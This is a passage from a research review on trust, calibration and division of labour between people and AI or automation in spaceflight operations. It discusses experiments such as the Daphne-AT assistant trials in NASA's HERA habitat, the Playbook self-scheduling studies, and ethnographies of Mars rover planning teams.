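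Participants noticed the difference in their role. One wrote of the veto condition, "I did not like not having any control and just reviewing". Rated trust did not differ significantly between the four conditions, although behaviour did. However, Rebensky and colleagues excluded six people as outliers because their trust ratings, or the number of photographs they took themselves, were far from the average. Those may have been the people whose trust least matched the drones' reliability.

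In mission control, the nearest equivalent of consent is for operators to inspect a ground-based scheduler's plan before uplinking it. The experiment supports that arrangement over one in which software submits its work and people have to look for mistakes themselves. It is weaker evidence about onboard software on Mars, because the drone supervisors could correct a label within seconds, which operators on Earth could not do.

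Appearance also affects trust, even when it is unrelated to reliability. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, had 31 people guide aircraft to a landing strip in a simple air-traffic game while a software agent recommended routes. Before each trial, participants saw the agent as either a human-like or a machine-like figure in army green, with one, two or three stars. Participants held two stars. All six versions of the agent made errors at the same rate, so a well-calibrated person would have treated them all alike.

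Participants' odds of accepting a recommendation were about a third lower when the agent looked like a machine than when it looked human-like. The odds were 1.56 times as high for a one-star agent as for a three-star one. Gall and Stanton had predicted the reverse, based on military experience. Participants also rated the agent's share of the blame after every trial, whatever the result. Among human-like agents, they blamed three-star agents more than one-star agents, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.92 points on the harder missions.

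The findings on rank need caution because participants gave nearly identical answers for all the ranks when asked whether their partner had been a leader or a follower, so the stars may not have conveyed rank at all. The human-like figures did come across as more human, with an average score of 4.8 against 2.0. The measure of trust was crude because it counted every ignored recommendation as distrust, including those participants were too busy to read. Participants accepted only about a fifth of all recommendations. The regression also used 8,195 decisions from just 31 people. Each person's repeated choices are not independent, so the odds are less certain than they would be if every decision came from a different person.

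With those reservations, the result is relevant to the debate over calling AI a "teammate". Critics of the label expect human-like features to make people trust a machine more than its reliability warrants. In this game, a human face and a recorded greeting changed how often people followed advice of the same quality.

### Whether pairs beat the better partner

If a person and an AI each catch some of the other's mistakes, together they should outperform either one alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, 2024) tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure known as Hedges' g, to compare results from tasks as different as a medical task and a house-price task.

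On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Where people were stronger than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments in which people and an AI sorted real hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. With photographs of birds, the AI alone was also right 73 percent of the time, but people alone reached 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well also know when to overrule the AI. People who could barely spot a fake review had little basis for judging when the AI was wrong.

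That meta-analysis mostly covered older, non-generative systems. The same researchers have since updated it with *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a study of generative AI only, which used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35), so more capable AI has not removed the problem.

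Only 171 of the new results apply to that second comparison, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. The individual results also vary too widely for either average to predict the outcome in a particular control room. The automated method may have introduced errors, since the researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage. But two largely separate bodies of evidence point in the same direction, so a fluke is unlikely.

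When a human-AI team performs worse than the better of its two members, the shortfall matters most where managers could give the job to either one alone. They often cannot in mission control, where the flight director must answer for every command, however accurate the software is. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in their 2024 paper that comparing the team with people alone is useful when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, and on that comparison the evidence favours using AI. But if the software is more accurate than the person, a human check may reduce accuracy, and would then have to be justified by accountability or by rare cases the test did not cover.

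The pessimistic average may also partly reflect how researchers run experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was one session with a median of 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right, so participants had to judge the AI's reliability without finding out how reliable it had been.

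Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. The combination tended to beat the better partner when people received both explanations and feedback (g = 0.30), though the estimate was uncertain enough that there may be no effect. It did clearly worse than the better partner when they received explanations without feedback (g = −0.31). Explanations can make wrong advice sound convincing, and feedback helps people learn which explanations to believe. But no study in the set deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the experiments might explain the gap.

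If Berger and colleagues are right, users of a diagnostic assistant will be slow to learn when to overrule it, because faults are too rare to give them much feedback.

### Deciding who should decide

In the 2026 update, results were better where people and AI took different parts of a task. Engineers often use a second program, called a rejector, to assign the parts. It looks at each case and either lets the AI answer or passes the case to a person. Websites moderate posts this way, using software to remove obvious violations and send doubtful posts to staff.

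In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically when a rejector should hand a case to a person. The rejector should do so when the probability that the person will be right, given the information available to the software, is higher than the AI's confidence in its own best answer. It estimates the person's probability of being right by sorting cases into groups and using the person's success rate in each group.

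Their main theorem is that, if those rates are accurate, the rejector makes as few errors as possible if and only if no group mixes cases that should go to the person with cases that should go to the AI. Avoiding such mixed groups becomes harder as the person's expertise becomes more specialised. A propulsion controller might be excellent at recognising one kind of valve fault and poor at recognising a similar-looking one, so the rejector would need to distinguish the two. If the controller's expertise were specialised enough, the rejector would have to capture so much of it that there would be little reason to ask the controller.

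A more serious problem arises when the person has information the software lacks. Suppose a program identifies the cause of a certain pattern of pressure readings correctly 80 percent of the time. In half of these cases, the crew has said something over the radio that helps the flight controller, who is then right 95 percent of the time. In the other half, the controller has only the readings and is right 55 percent of the time. The rejector has no access to the radio, so it can use only the controller's average accuracy, which is 75 percent. Because this is lower than the program's accuracy, the rejector gives every case to the program, and the team is right 80 percent of the time. A rejector with access to the crew's remarks would give the controller the half of cases where those remarks help, and the team would be right 87.5 percent of the time.

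More data will not close that gap, because the readings look the same in both halves. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the gap vanishes only when the hidden information never changes which of the two is more likely to be right. Otherwise the rejector cannot achieve the ideal division of decisions, although it can still make the best choice on average.

Combining the two answers avoids this problem, since the controller's answer already reflects what the crew said. But the methods that Nalisnick and colleagues studied use the person's answer without any measure of how sure the person was, so they lose part of what the person knows. When the researchers combined a classifier with real people's labels for the same images, the best-calibrated version of the classifier never gave the best combined result.

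The theorem covers single classifications in which the person and the program do not communicate. In a control room, a controller who has heard the crew can claim the case, or type in what they said so that the program can use it. Either step means that a rejector with access only to the readings no longer makes the decision, and both resemble what colleagues do when one of them has new information. Operators can also lack information that the machine will have. When they decide in advance which choices to leave to a rover, they do not know what its battery and temperature readings will be that afternoon.

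### Students, short sessions and artificial stakes

Most of these results come from people who had never done the job they were simulating. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and over half of the drone supervisors had no experience with drones. An experienced rover planner can compare a suggested route with drives they remember, whereas a novice has little to go on except the AI's recent record and how it presents its advice. The bird and hotel-review results suggest that expertise helps people overrule an AI when it is wrong. But experts also have habits and professional pride that might lead them to reject sound advice, and experiments on students cannot show whether this happens.

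Short sessions also force researchers to make the AI fail often enough for participants to notice. In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference*, Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025) asked ten students to oversee a simulated robot arm on the International Space Station for about an hour. The arm put coloured cubes in the right place either 90 or 30 percent of the time. Engineers would take a real arm with a 30 percent success rate out of service, so nobody would need to calibrate their trust in it. Operators are more likely to face a system that works for hundreds of sols and then fails in an unfamiliar way. Trials lasting 40 seconds or five minutes cannot reproduce the complacency that might develop over that time, or the effect of one serious failure on a team that must keep using the software.

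The stakes were also low. Lee and See's definition of trust requires exposure to harm, and participants in these studies risked at most a bonus payment, a poor score or the loss of a simulated convoy. Fear of losing a spacecraft might make operators check a program's output more carefully, but it might also make them glad to let the program make decisions they don't want to be responsible for.

Finally, each participant worked alone, so nobody else could catch their mistakes before they were recorded in the results. In a control room, a second person may catch an error before anyone sends a command, or several people may each assume somebody else has checked.

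## Spaceflight simulations: fault diagnosis, scheduling and explanations

Studies in simulated spacecraft avoid some of these limits. Participants manage life-support failures or a crew's timetable, and some live together in isolation for weeks. They play astronauts, but mission control does much of this work today.

### Moving diagnosis from the ground to the crew

When a reading drifts on a spacecraft near Earth, a flight controller can see it within seconds and talk the crew through a repair, but a crew near Mars might wait up to 45 minutes for an answer from Earth. In the podcast interview *This Week in Space 175 Transcript* (TWiT, 2025), Daniel Selva, an aerospace engineer at Texas A&M University, gives the example of carbon dioxide building up in the cabin. Mission control might not have time to intervene, so the crew would have to make the spacecraft safe themselves, or at least start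 looking for the cause.

*Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an onboard AI agent take over some of mission control's tasks and become the crew's first point of contact in an emergency. *From Space to Street*, a NASA slide deck on autonomy, divides the work by urgency. Onboard systems would automate as much as they safely could, the crew would act as sensors and flexible problem-solvers, and the ground would manage everything that wasn't urgent. UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes research on moving more of mission control's work on board, using software that reproduces its capabilities inside a spacecraft or even a spacesuit.

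Under such an arrangement, software would monitor the readings and search first for a cause, and the crew would judge the diagnosis and carry out the repair. Much of the controllers' knowledge would still be on board, because they would have helped write the failure patterns and procedures before launch, as controllers wrote the flight rules for Apollo. But a crew near Mars would have to start working out any unforeseen problem without the controllers.

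A direct test would compare software with a ground team whose replies are delayed. The Austrian Space Forum's *AMADEE-24 Science Series* (2024) describes such an experiment on an analog mission, a simulated space mission on Earth with a crew living in isolation. Crew members did a task with no support, with an AI chatbot, with a support centre that they could reach only after a ten-minute delay, or with both the chatbot and the centre. Researchers at Texas A&M have run a longer series of trials with an assistant called Daphne-AT, but they compared it with written documents instead of a delayed ground team.

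### How Daphne-AT handles a fault

Daphne-AT deals with anomalies in life-support equipment (another version of Daphne helps engineers design satellites). According to Texas A&M Engineering, the software monitors live readings, such as the concentrations of oxygen, carbon dioxide and trace contaminants, and alerts the crew when one is outside its normal range.

Daphne-AT then looks for a cause by comparing the readings with the signatures of known anomalies, meaning the patterns of readings they usually produce. For example, high carbon dioxide together with low oxygen and high humidity suggests that the equipment that removes carbon dioxide has failed. The signatures are stored in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) describes a graph with several hundred entries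 and links, which connect equipment to the anomalies that affect it and to the procedures for fixing those anomalies. Several causes can fit the same readings, and a later version of the assistant shows how likely they are. The crew member then opens the procedure linked to the chosen cause and carries it out by hand.

The first version of the assistant could not use anything the crew noticed. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, by Dutta, Josan and colleagues, gives the example of readings that could mean either a clogged filter or a faulty sensor. A crew member could find out which by looking at the filter, but had no way to tell the assistant what they saw. The same problem arises when a program cannot receive a radio message, and such an arrangement falls short of what Klein and colleagues call common ground. Dutta and colleagues planned a version that would ask the crew member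 to inspect the filter and then update its diagnosis.

They also had to drop the assistant's language interface for its first trials with isolated crews. Speech recognition worked much worse in the habitat than in the laboratory, probably because of echo, and crew members handling hardware needed a way to start a conversation by voice alone.

### Twelve students in the laboratory

In *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution*, Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested Daphne-AT with twelve students, who worked alone in a 3D model of a space habitat. Each student faced five anomalies with the assistant and five without it, in separate sessions. Without it, they used a manual of about ten pages that described the equipment, its typical faults and the repairs.

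The students resolved more anomalies with the assistant and took less time. An earlier summary, Josan, Dutta and colleagues' *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (2022), reports that they resolved an average of 4.1 out of five anomalies with the assistant and 2.7 without it. Scores on a standard workload questionnaire fell from about 66 to 46 when they used the assistant. More than 70 percent of the students considered it reliable and trustworthy.

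The result for situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next) was less clear. The students' average rating of their own awareness rose from 4.41 to 5.19, but the change narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). The 2025 paper does report improvements in two components of that rating, understanding and the demand on attention.

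Twelve students is a small sample, but each worked both with and without the assistant, so differences in ability between them cannot explain the gain. A more serious limitation is that Daphne-AT was almost always right, as Selva told TWiT, so a student who accepted every diagnosis without thinking would have done well. The experiment therefore measured how much a correct assistant helps novices, but could not test whether they would notice a wrong diagnosis.

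### Trials with crews in HERA

Selva's group then took the assistant to the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston where crews of four live for 45 days. *When people start getting real*, a study of how people live together in such habitats, describes the crews as "astronaut-like": psychologically resilient people aged 30 to 55 with advanced degrees in science or engineering. The crew members who used Daphne-AT included engineers, pilots and nurses.

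In *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, Selva, Josan and colleagues describe the procedure for the first of these missions, which ran from October to December 2021. Each of the four crew members worked alone on six anomalies, three with the assistant and three without. They then worked together on six harder ones, again with the assistant for half. Selva and colleagues wrote that all their results up to that point, from HERA and the laboratory, showed significant improvements in performance, workload and situation awareness.

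The benefit in HERA did not persist as more crews took part. Texas A&M Engineering reports that, with eight crews of four, the assistant did not significantly affect how long people took to resolve anomalies. The trials could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because eight crews provide only eight independent sets of results for the group sessions. But a gain as large and consistent as the students' should have been visible.

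Accounts of the trials give different sample sizes. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) analyses 16 people from one campaign of four missions. *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6* (Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez) gives the same number for Campaign 6, in which the Daphne-AT trials began. Eight crews of four make 32 people, or two campaigns, which fits Selva's statement to TWiT that his group had run two studies in HERA. Josan's trust scores therefore come from 16 people, while the finding about time appears to come from all 32.

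### Why the benefit disappeared

Several conditions changed between the laboratory and the habitat.

| | Laboratory | HERA |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Graduate students | Engineers, pilots, nurses and other professionals |
| Time to get used to the assistant | About two hours | Up to 45 days |
| Way of working | Alone | Alone, then in groups of four |
| Help available without the assistant | Ten-page manual | One-page emergency chart |
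| Result with the assistant | More anomalies resolved, in less time | No significant change in time |

Selva attributed part of the difference to experience and training, according to Texas A&M Engineering. Experienced people may have had less to gain because they would have resolved most anomalies quickly without the assistant. Professional experience alone probably does not explain the difference, because a nurse or an airline pilot would not already know how to repair a carbon dioxide remover. Practice with the habitat's equipment is a more plausible explanation. If practice was the cause, the assistant should have helped more at the start of a mission, which researchers could check by comparing early and late sessions.

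Selva's favoured explanation for the HERA result is the emergency chart, a large table that lists each anomaly's signature, cause and procedure, modelled on charts that crews use on the International Space Station. Daphne-AT's knowledge graph contains much the same information, because the researchers built it largely from HERA procedures. For a familiar fault, a crew member could use the chart to find the right procedure as fast as the software did. If this explanation is right, the assistant was equally good in both settings, and the students gained so much because their alternative was a ten-page manual. Giving the chart to a new group of students would be a simple way to test this. If the assistant then gave them no advantage, the chart could explain the HERA result without expertise or long training playing a part.

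Selva expects assistants to be more useful for complex or unknown anomalies. His group made some scenarios harder by having one failure trigger another, or by combining two at once. But an assistant that matches stored signatures helps least with a fault whose signature nobody has stored, so Selva's expectation depends on software that can reason about faults it has no record of. The HERA trials are weak evidence about how well current AI would do that. Selva described Daphne-AT as a way to study how people work with an assistant, not as the most advanced AI available, and he and his colleagues called the first prototype's diagnostic methods relatively unsophisticated.

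The podcast's hosts wondered whether the older crews had trusted the software less. Selva replied that trust varied a good deal between individuals but did not differ significantly between the students and the crews. But he recalled that a couple of commercial pilots, at least one of them also the mission's commander, were more reluctant to use it because they felt responsible for the outcome and wanted to keep control. Their reaction fits Shneiderman's argument that someone has to answer for the result, though two or so people cannot account for the average of 32.

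### What the trust scores can support

Josan's figures are consistent with Selva's answer. The average trust scores (± standard error) were 30.67 ± 2.83 for the students, 25.95 ± 3.03 for crew members working alone and 30.60 ± 3.14 for crew members working in groups. Josan (2024) gives the same scores in *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* and treats the students as novices and the crews as experts.

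The scores come from a widely used questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, in which people rate twelve statements about a system from 1 to 7. Seven statements are favourable, for example that the system is reliable, and five are unfavourable, for example that it is deceptive. Researchers often reverse the unfavourable ratings and average all twelve, which gives a score between 1 and 7. Josan's scores are too high to be averages, so they must be some kind of total. If Josan subtracted the unfavourable ratings from the favourable ones, scores could range from −28 to 44, and 30 would indicate fairly high trust. If Josan reversed the unfavourable ratings and added all twelve, scores could range from 12 to 84, and 30 would indicate distrust. Subtraction is more likely, because most of the students called the assistant trustworthy.

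Either way, the gaps are too small to support a conclusion. A standard error indicates how much an average would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with other people. The students scored 4.72 points higher than crew members working alone, and the standard error of that difference is √(2.83² + 3.03²), or about 4.15. The difference is only 1.1 times its standard error, and researchers usually look for a difference about twice the standard error. The true gap could plausibly be anything from 13 points in the students' favour to 4 points in the crews' favour.

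Crew members' trust ratings were 4.65 points higher in groups than alone. Because the same 16 people gave both ratings, the difference would be statistically significant only if the two sets of ratings had a correlation of about 0.75 or more. Even then, working in a group might not be the reason, since the group sessions came later and involved harder anomalies. Daphne-AT was nearly always right, so a higher rating would not indicate over-reliance, and the most trusting person may have been the best calibrated.

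### Crews that plan their own day

Scheduling may also move from the ground to the crew. On today's missions, a large team of flight controllers draws up the astronauts' timetable, and an astronaut who falls behind has to arrange changes with them. NASA has developed a program called Playbook to let crews make and change their own schedules. A crew member drags activities onto a timeline, and the program highlights in red any that break a constraint. The person proposes the plan and the software checks it, whereas on Perseverance the software computes the schedule.

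HERA crews have used Playbook to plan some of their own days. Marquez's *Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling* (2025) reports preliminary data in which crews also chose to move about one in four of the activities they were free to reschedule. About half of the changes in start time were half an hour or less, and about a sixth were five minutes or less. Crew members often moved an activity up to the current time or postponed one that was about to start, so that the timetable matched what they were doing. When Mars is far from Earth, getting the ground to approve a five-minute change would take more than five minutes.

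The drawback of self-scheduling is the crew time it takes. Marquez's team allowed each crew 75 minutes to plan one day, and now thinks a crew with software aids can do it in under an hour. One aid proposes a correction when activities conflict, and another marks where on the timeline an activity cannot go. Karasinski and colleagues found that people using aids finished 20 percent sooner and broke 33 percent fewer constraints, but with only 16 crew members neither difference was statistically significant.

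In a separate experiment, Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski studied what makes people trust Playbook (*The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*). They recruited 31 people, most with little scheduling experience. Working remotely, some placed 24 activities on a nearly empty timeline, while others rearranged one that was already mostly full. After nine rounds, the participants filled in Jian's trust questionnaire and another on how easy and pleasant the program was to use.

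Average trust was 5.94 on the seven-point scale. It did not correlate significantly with people's general tendency to trust automation, their confidence with technology, their workload or their scheduling experience. Trust rose with most usability ratings, including how attractive (r = 0.69), dependable (r = 0.67) and efficient (r = 0.64) people found the program.

Marquez and colleagues conclude that making software easier to use may build trust in it. The correlations cannot establish this, because people who trusted the program for other reasons may also have rated it more generously. "Dependable" is also one of the qualities rated on the trust questionnaire, so some overlap was inevitable. Playbook worked equally reliably for everyone, so the differences in trust could not reflect differences in its reliability, as calibrated trust would. If a pleasant interface does increase trust, it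 might do so just as much for a scheduler that makes mistakes. Marquez and colleagues warn that adding more automation to such tools could lead people to accept errors.

### Explaining a diagnosis

Explanations might help a crew tell a good diagnosis from a bad one, but they might also make both more convincing. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*. They split 30 participants into three groups and set Daphne's accuracy to high for one, medium for another and low for the third. Each participant did one session with explanations of Daphne's recommendations and one without.

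Participants performed better with explanations and reported more trust, more confidence and better situation awareness. These results are more favourable than the mixed ones in Raees and Papangelis's review. The assistant's accuracy affected participants' performance and confidence but had no significant effect on their trust in it, which suggests that their trust was not well calibrated.

That finding needs some caution, since each group had only about ten people and each person experienced only one level of accuracy. Selva told TWiT that in his group's later studies, which varied the accuracy, trust rose and fell depending on whether Daphne had been right. Both observations could be true, since a participant might lose trust after a wrong diagnosis, regain it after the next right one, and finish the session with much the same rating as someone whose assistant had made fewer mistakes.

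An explanation can also be anything from a single word to a page of reasoning. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), a University of Colorado study, compared different types in a simulator where the situation kept changing. The researchers measured performance, workload, trust and situation awareness, and asked people which type they preferred. Separating preference from performance helps designers because an operator may like an explanation that is quick to read but leaves out the detail needed to catch an error.

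The amount of detail in an explanation seems to matter most when the evidence is ambiguous. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), participants diagnosed simulated spacecraft anomalies, some with a fairly clear cause and some without. In one session, Daphne described the likelihood of a cause in words. In the other, it gave numbers and a detailed justification. People did markedly worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the detailed version was especially helpful in those cases. Because the numbers and the justification came together, the experiment does not show which of them helped. The numbers alone could be useful to a crew choosing between a clogged filter and a faulty sensor. If the two are almost equally likely, someone should look at the filter before replacing anything.

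## Field studies and interviews: how mission teams decide and what operators want from AI

The participants in these simulations judged software alone or in a crew of four. On a working rover mission, dozens of people with different aims have to accept a plan before anyone sends it to the rover. The sociologist Janet Vertesi joined the Mars Exploration Rover team, which ran Spirit and Opportunity, and studied it from 2006 to 2008, according to New Books Network's *Janet Vertesi, Seeing Like a Rover*. As an ethnographer, she sat in on meetings and followed the daily work instead of setting tasks or handing out questionnaires.

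### How the Mars Exploration Rover team decided

Much research on people and robots concerns one person with one machine. Vertesi argues that spacecraft are different because large groups decide, through their interactions, what the robot does and where it goes. On the rover team, scientists wanted data, engineers wanted the rovers to survive, and geologists disagreed among themselves about what to study. Massimo Mazzotti, reviewing her book, explains that the team polled its members on whether they were "happy", and the rover did not move until every member had said yes. If someone said no, the team had an agreed way to proceed.

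The arguments were often about images. Scientists recoloured the rovers' images to bring out particular features, then had to agree on what they showed. In Mazzotti's account of the book, an image shows something clearly only once people agree on what they see in it. A program that labels ground as safe to drive on would do so before the team had discussed the image, and the team would still need to discuss it.

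New members gradually learned to "see like a Rover", as one of them put it. The Space Review quotes Vertesi's description of people using their feet, arms and eyes to act out a rover digging a trench with its wheels. She began to feel a stiffness in her body that she associated with Spirit's stuck wheel and Opportunity's bad shoulder joint. Acting out a movement helped people work out what the rover could do. In a 2012 article, Vertesi argues that these habits also helped maintain the team's social order. If software drafted most of the movements, operators would get less of this practice, and they might find it harder to notice when a drafted movement was too much for the rover.

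In a 2008 paper, Vertesi wrote of the team's sympathy for its "robotic teammates", and Mazzotti calls the rover "truly a member of the team". Neither means a partner that can keep a commitment or negotiate a goal, as theorists of teamwork do. People identified with Spirit and Opportunity and cared what happened to them, but the rovers took no part in the meetings. Vertesi writes elsewhere that the robots appear to explore by themselves while a large team on Earth makes the decisions.

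Those rovers had much less autonomy than Perseverance, and Mazzotti notes that Vertesi chose to study routine work instead of controversies and breakdowns. Her fieldwork is therefore good evidence of how people normally agree on a plan, but weaker evidence of how they would react if an AI proposed a bad one.

### Consensus on Mars, fairness at Saturn

Vertesi later compared the Mars team with the team of a spacecraft orbiting Saturn. Both faced what she calls "the bus problem", in which 300 people on a bus with one steering wheel and one camera have to decide where to go and what to photograph (quoted in Owens, 2025, *How Organizations & Teams Shape Science*).

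The Mars team wanted unanimity. When someone suggested a vote early in the mission, the team's leader answered, "No, we don't vote here!" In *Q&A with Janet Vertesi, Author of Shaping Science* (Issar, 2021), Vertesi said that the leader wanted to avoid creating factions, and that everyone had to be able to see themselves in a single plan.

The Saturn team wanted fairness when its groups negotiated over observing time, power and data. Each scientist belonged both to an instrument team and to a group working on a scientific theme. National Academies slides on the two missions quote a principle from the Saturn side: "We can't make everyone happy but we can make everyone equally unhappy." Each subgroup had its own way of working out what was fair, so when they met they had to reconcile their different ideas of fairness.

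Teams could therefore react quite differently to the same AI proposal. If a program collected a numerical priority from every scientist and returned the plan with the highest total, it would in effect be holding a vote, which the Mars team's leader refused to do. On that team, a single person who was "not happy" could still hold up the plan. The Saturn team might have found the arithmetic more familiar, since one of its leaders had brought in an economist to help set up a system of exchange, but a group that lost out would probably have asked what it would get in return. A crewed flight control room is closer to a plain hierarchy than either team was, and there the flight director could accept or reject the same recommendation alone.

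Each team's organisation also affected what it used its robot for. Members of the Mars team compared their rover to a Swiss army knife and preferred targets that several instruments could study together. Scientists on the Saturn team tended to do in-depth work with one instrument. They learned a lot about changes in the "spokes" that appear in the planet's rings and about the rings' temperatures, but Vertesi told Owens that, as far as she knew, most of them would not have asked whether one affected the other. Engineers who tuned a scheduler on either team's past plans could unintentionally carry that team's scientific habits into the next mission.

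Team members insisted to Vertesi that these differences arose because one machine was a rover and the other an orbiter. She disagrees, because NASA has since flown orbiters with teams like the Mars one and rovers with teams more like the Saturn one. She also found that people behaved differently depending on which mission they were dealing with, including some who dealt with both. The two missions also differ in their leaders, funding and history, so comparing them cannot show which part of a team's organisation matters most. But the comparison gives engineers a reason to doubt that a successful trial of planning software with one team will predict how another team receives it.

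### The argument against replacement

Vertesi (2023), in *NASA's Mars rovers could inspire a more ethical future for AI*, uses this research to argue against the "replacement myth", the belief that machines can and will take over people's work. The alternative is a mixed system, in which people and robots both act and affect one another. She warns that developers often see such systems as a step towards replacement, which can leave people with "ghost work", piecemeal tasks such as labelling data for a program meant to make them unnecessary. She would rather engineers built machines that do what people can't, and combined human and machine work towards a shared goal. For example, the rovers' cameras record infrared light that human eyes cannot see, and scientists then work out together what the pictures mean.

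Mars suits Vertesi's argument because nobody could have gone there to do the rovers' job. The argument is harder to apply to planning software, because people on Earth already schedule sols and draft routes. A program that does these things may extend one operator's abilities while taking work away from another. Vertesi also writes that the rovers' onboard AI cannot generate scientific findings. That was a fair description in 2023, but it does not show that this division of labour between people and machines will last.

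She also saw NASA engineers in tears when dust storms threatened Spirit and Opportunity. She attributes this to care that grows out of daily work and shared responsibility, not to any illusion that the rovers were human. Operators may never come to care about a scheduler in the same way, because it has no body whose movements they can mime or whose joints can stiffen, even if it does more of the planning than the rovers ever did.

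### Intent that forms in conversation

In a 2021 study, Chan and colleagues looked more closely at the discussions that produce a rover plan. They interviewed ten operators for about ten hours in total. Four had worked only on Curiosity and six on both Curiosity and Perseverance, and seven of the ten were veterans of Mars missions. The researchers categorized the activities the operators described and kept only the categories that recurred in at least three planning situations.

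Interviews depend on what people remember and choose to mention, so the later study of Perseverance relied on observation. Five researchers, working in pairs, wrote down in real time what operators said about planning decisions. Over five sols, Chan and colleagues logged 1,085 behaviours by about 45 people. They discarded about 500 as irrelevant, such as an operator repeating a sentence that a colleague had not heard, and sorted the other 585 into 19 "soft skills".

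In the interviews, operators talked most about bridging the gap between scientists and engineers, which made up 40 percent of the coded quotations. In the observation, bridging made up only 23 percent of behaviours, well behind keeping the group focused and on time, at 39 percent. Much of the drop comes from the researchers moving two bridging skills, sensing the mood of a room and acknowledging people's opinions, into a new category. Without those two, the 2021 interview figure would have been about 29 percent. People may also remember difficult negotiations better than routine reminders about deadlines.

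Some of these skills would be hard to write into a job description. One operator described following four online meetings at once to catch whatever another group needed to know. The same operator would give only the facts to a colleague who liked to make her own decisions, but would tell another which option seemed right. The later study also includes people who explain how a particular tool or algorithm works. The 2021 interviewees also associated these skills with specific roles, which the teams created months after operations began, when they had discovered how much coordination the work required.

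These discussions change what the scientists want and how clearly they express it. According to Chan and colleagues (2021), the scientists start with rough estimates of what they could observe and what resources they will have. As data arrive and engineers run simulations, they compare and argue over possible plans and become more precise.

Planning software that needs users to state everything they want at the start would miss these changes. For example, a geologist might enter an outcrop as the top priority in the morning. By midday, the team has learned that photographing it in the best light would delay the drive by a sol, and the geologist would now settle for two quick pictures. Software that treated the morning's entry as final would produce an excellent schedule for observations the team no longer wanted.

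Delegating choices to the rover makes this harder. Operators must say what they would want in conditions they can't yet see, such as which observation to drop if the battery is low. If the battery, temperature and drive length could each be low, normal or high, operators already have 27 combinations to consider. The Onboard Planner's interface records part of this intent as activities and limits on them, but operators still have to work out what to enter.

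Chan and colleagues recommend that software establish a team's intent through repeated exchanges. A program might offer three workable plans early in the day, then revise them in response to the scientists' objections. Language models make such a conversation far easier to build than it was in 2021, but the conversation would also give the software some influence over what the team ends up wanting. Some operators already narrow the options that everyone else sees, and one stressed that this made them a facilitator, not the decision maker. A program in that position could steer a team by leaving out a plan that nobody thought to request.

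The researchers also expect missions to need a new specialist who mediates between the scientists and the autonomous system, much as coordinators now mediate between scientists and engineers. They advise designers to keep that job simple so that the mission does not depend on one person.

Neither study included people negotiating a plan with an AI. The observation took place about two years into Perseverance's operations, probably before the Onboard Planner took over the daily plan. The two studies describe the conversation an AI collaborator would have to join, but don't show how well it would do.

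### Whom the researchers asked about AI

Other researchers have asked space professionals directly what they want from AI, but few of the people they reached work in mission control.

Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five people from five aerospace companies in November 2023 for *Robot, Take the Joystick*. Most were engineers who had become project managers or executives, and only one had worked as a spacecraft operator. Their views matter because people in such jobs decide how much autonomy a spacecraft gets. Their accounts of operators' feelings, however, are mostly second-hand.

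Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, studied future users of MACHINA, a US Space Force program that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes to track satellites and other objects in orbit. They used cognitive task analysis, in which interviewers take experienced people through their work and ask about times they had to improvise. The paper's table of participants lists seven interviewees, but its text counts eight: three who were testing the software for its developers, four from a squadron that watches for threats to satellites, and one who operated telescopes in the existing network. Because the program was still in development, the squadron members and the telescope operator described what they would want from it without long experience of using it.

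Anderson's (2026) doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, reports an anonymous survey of NASA astronauts and "analog astronauts", who take part in simulated missions. Anderson sent it to 123 people in the summer of 2025; 27 started it and 25 finished. About three in ten had been to space. None answered as ground operators, though astronauts would take over some of mission control's work on a voyage to Mars.

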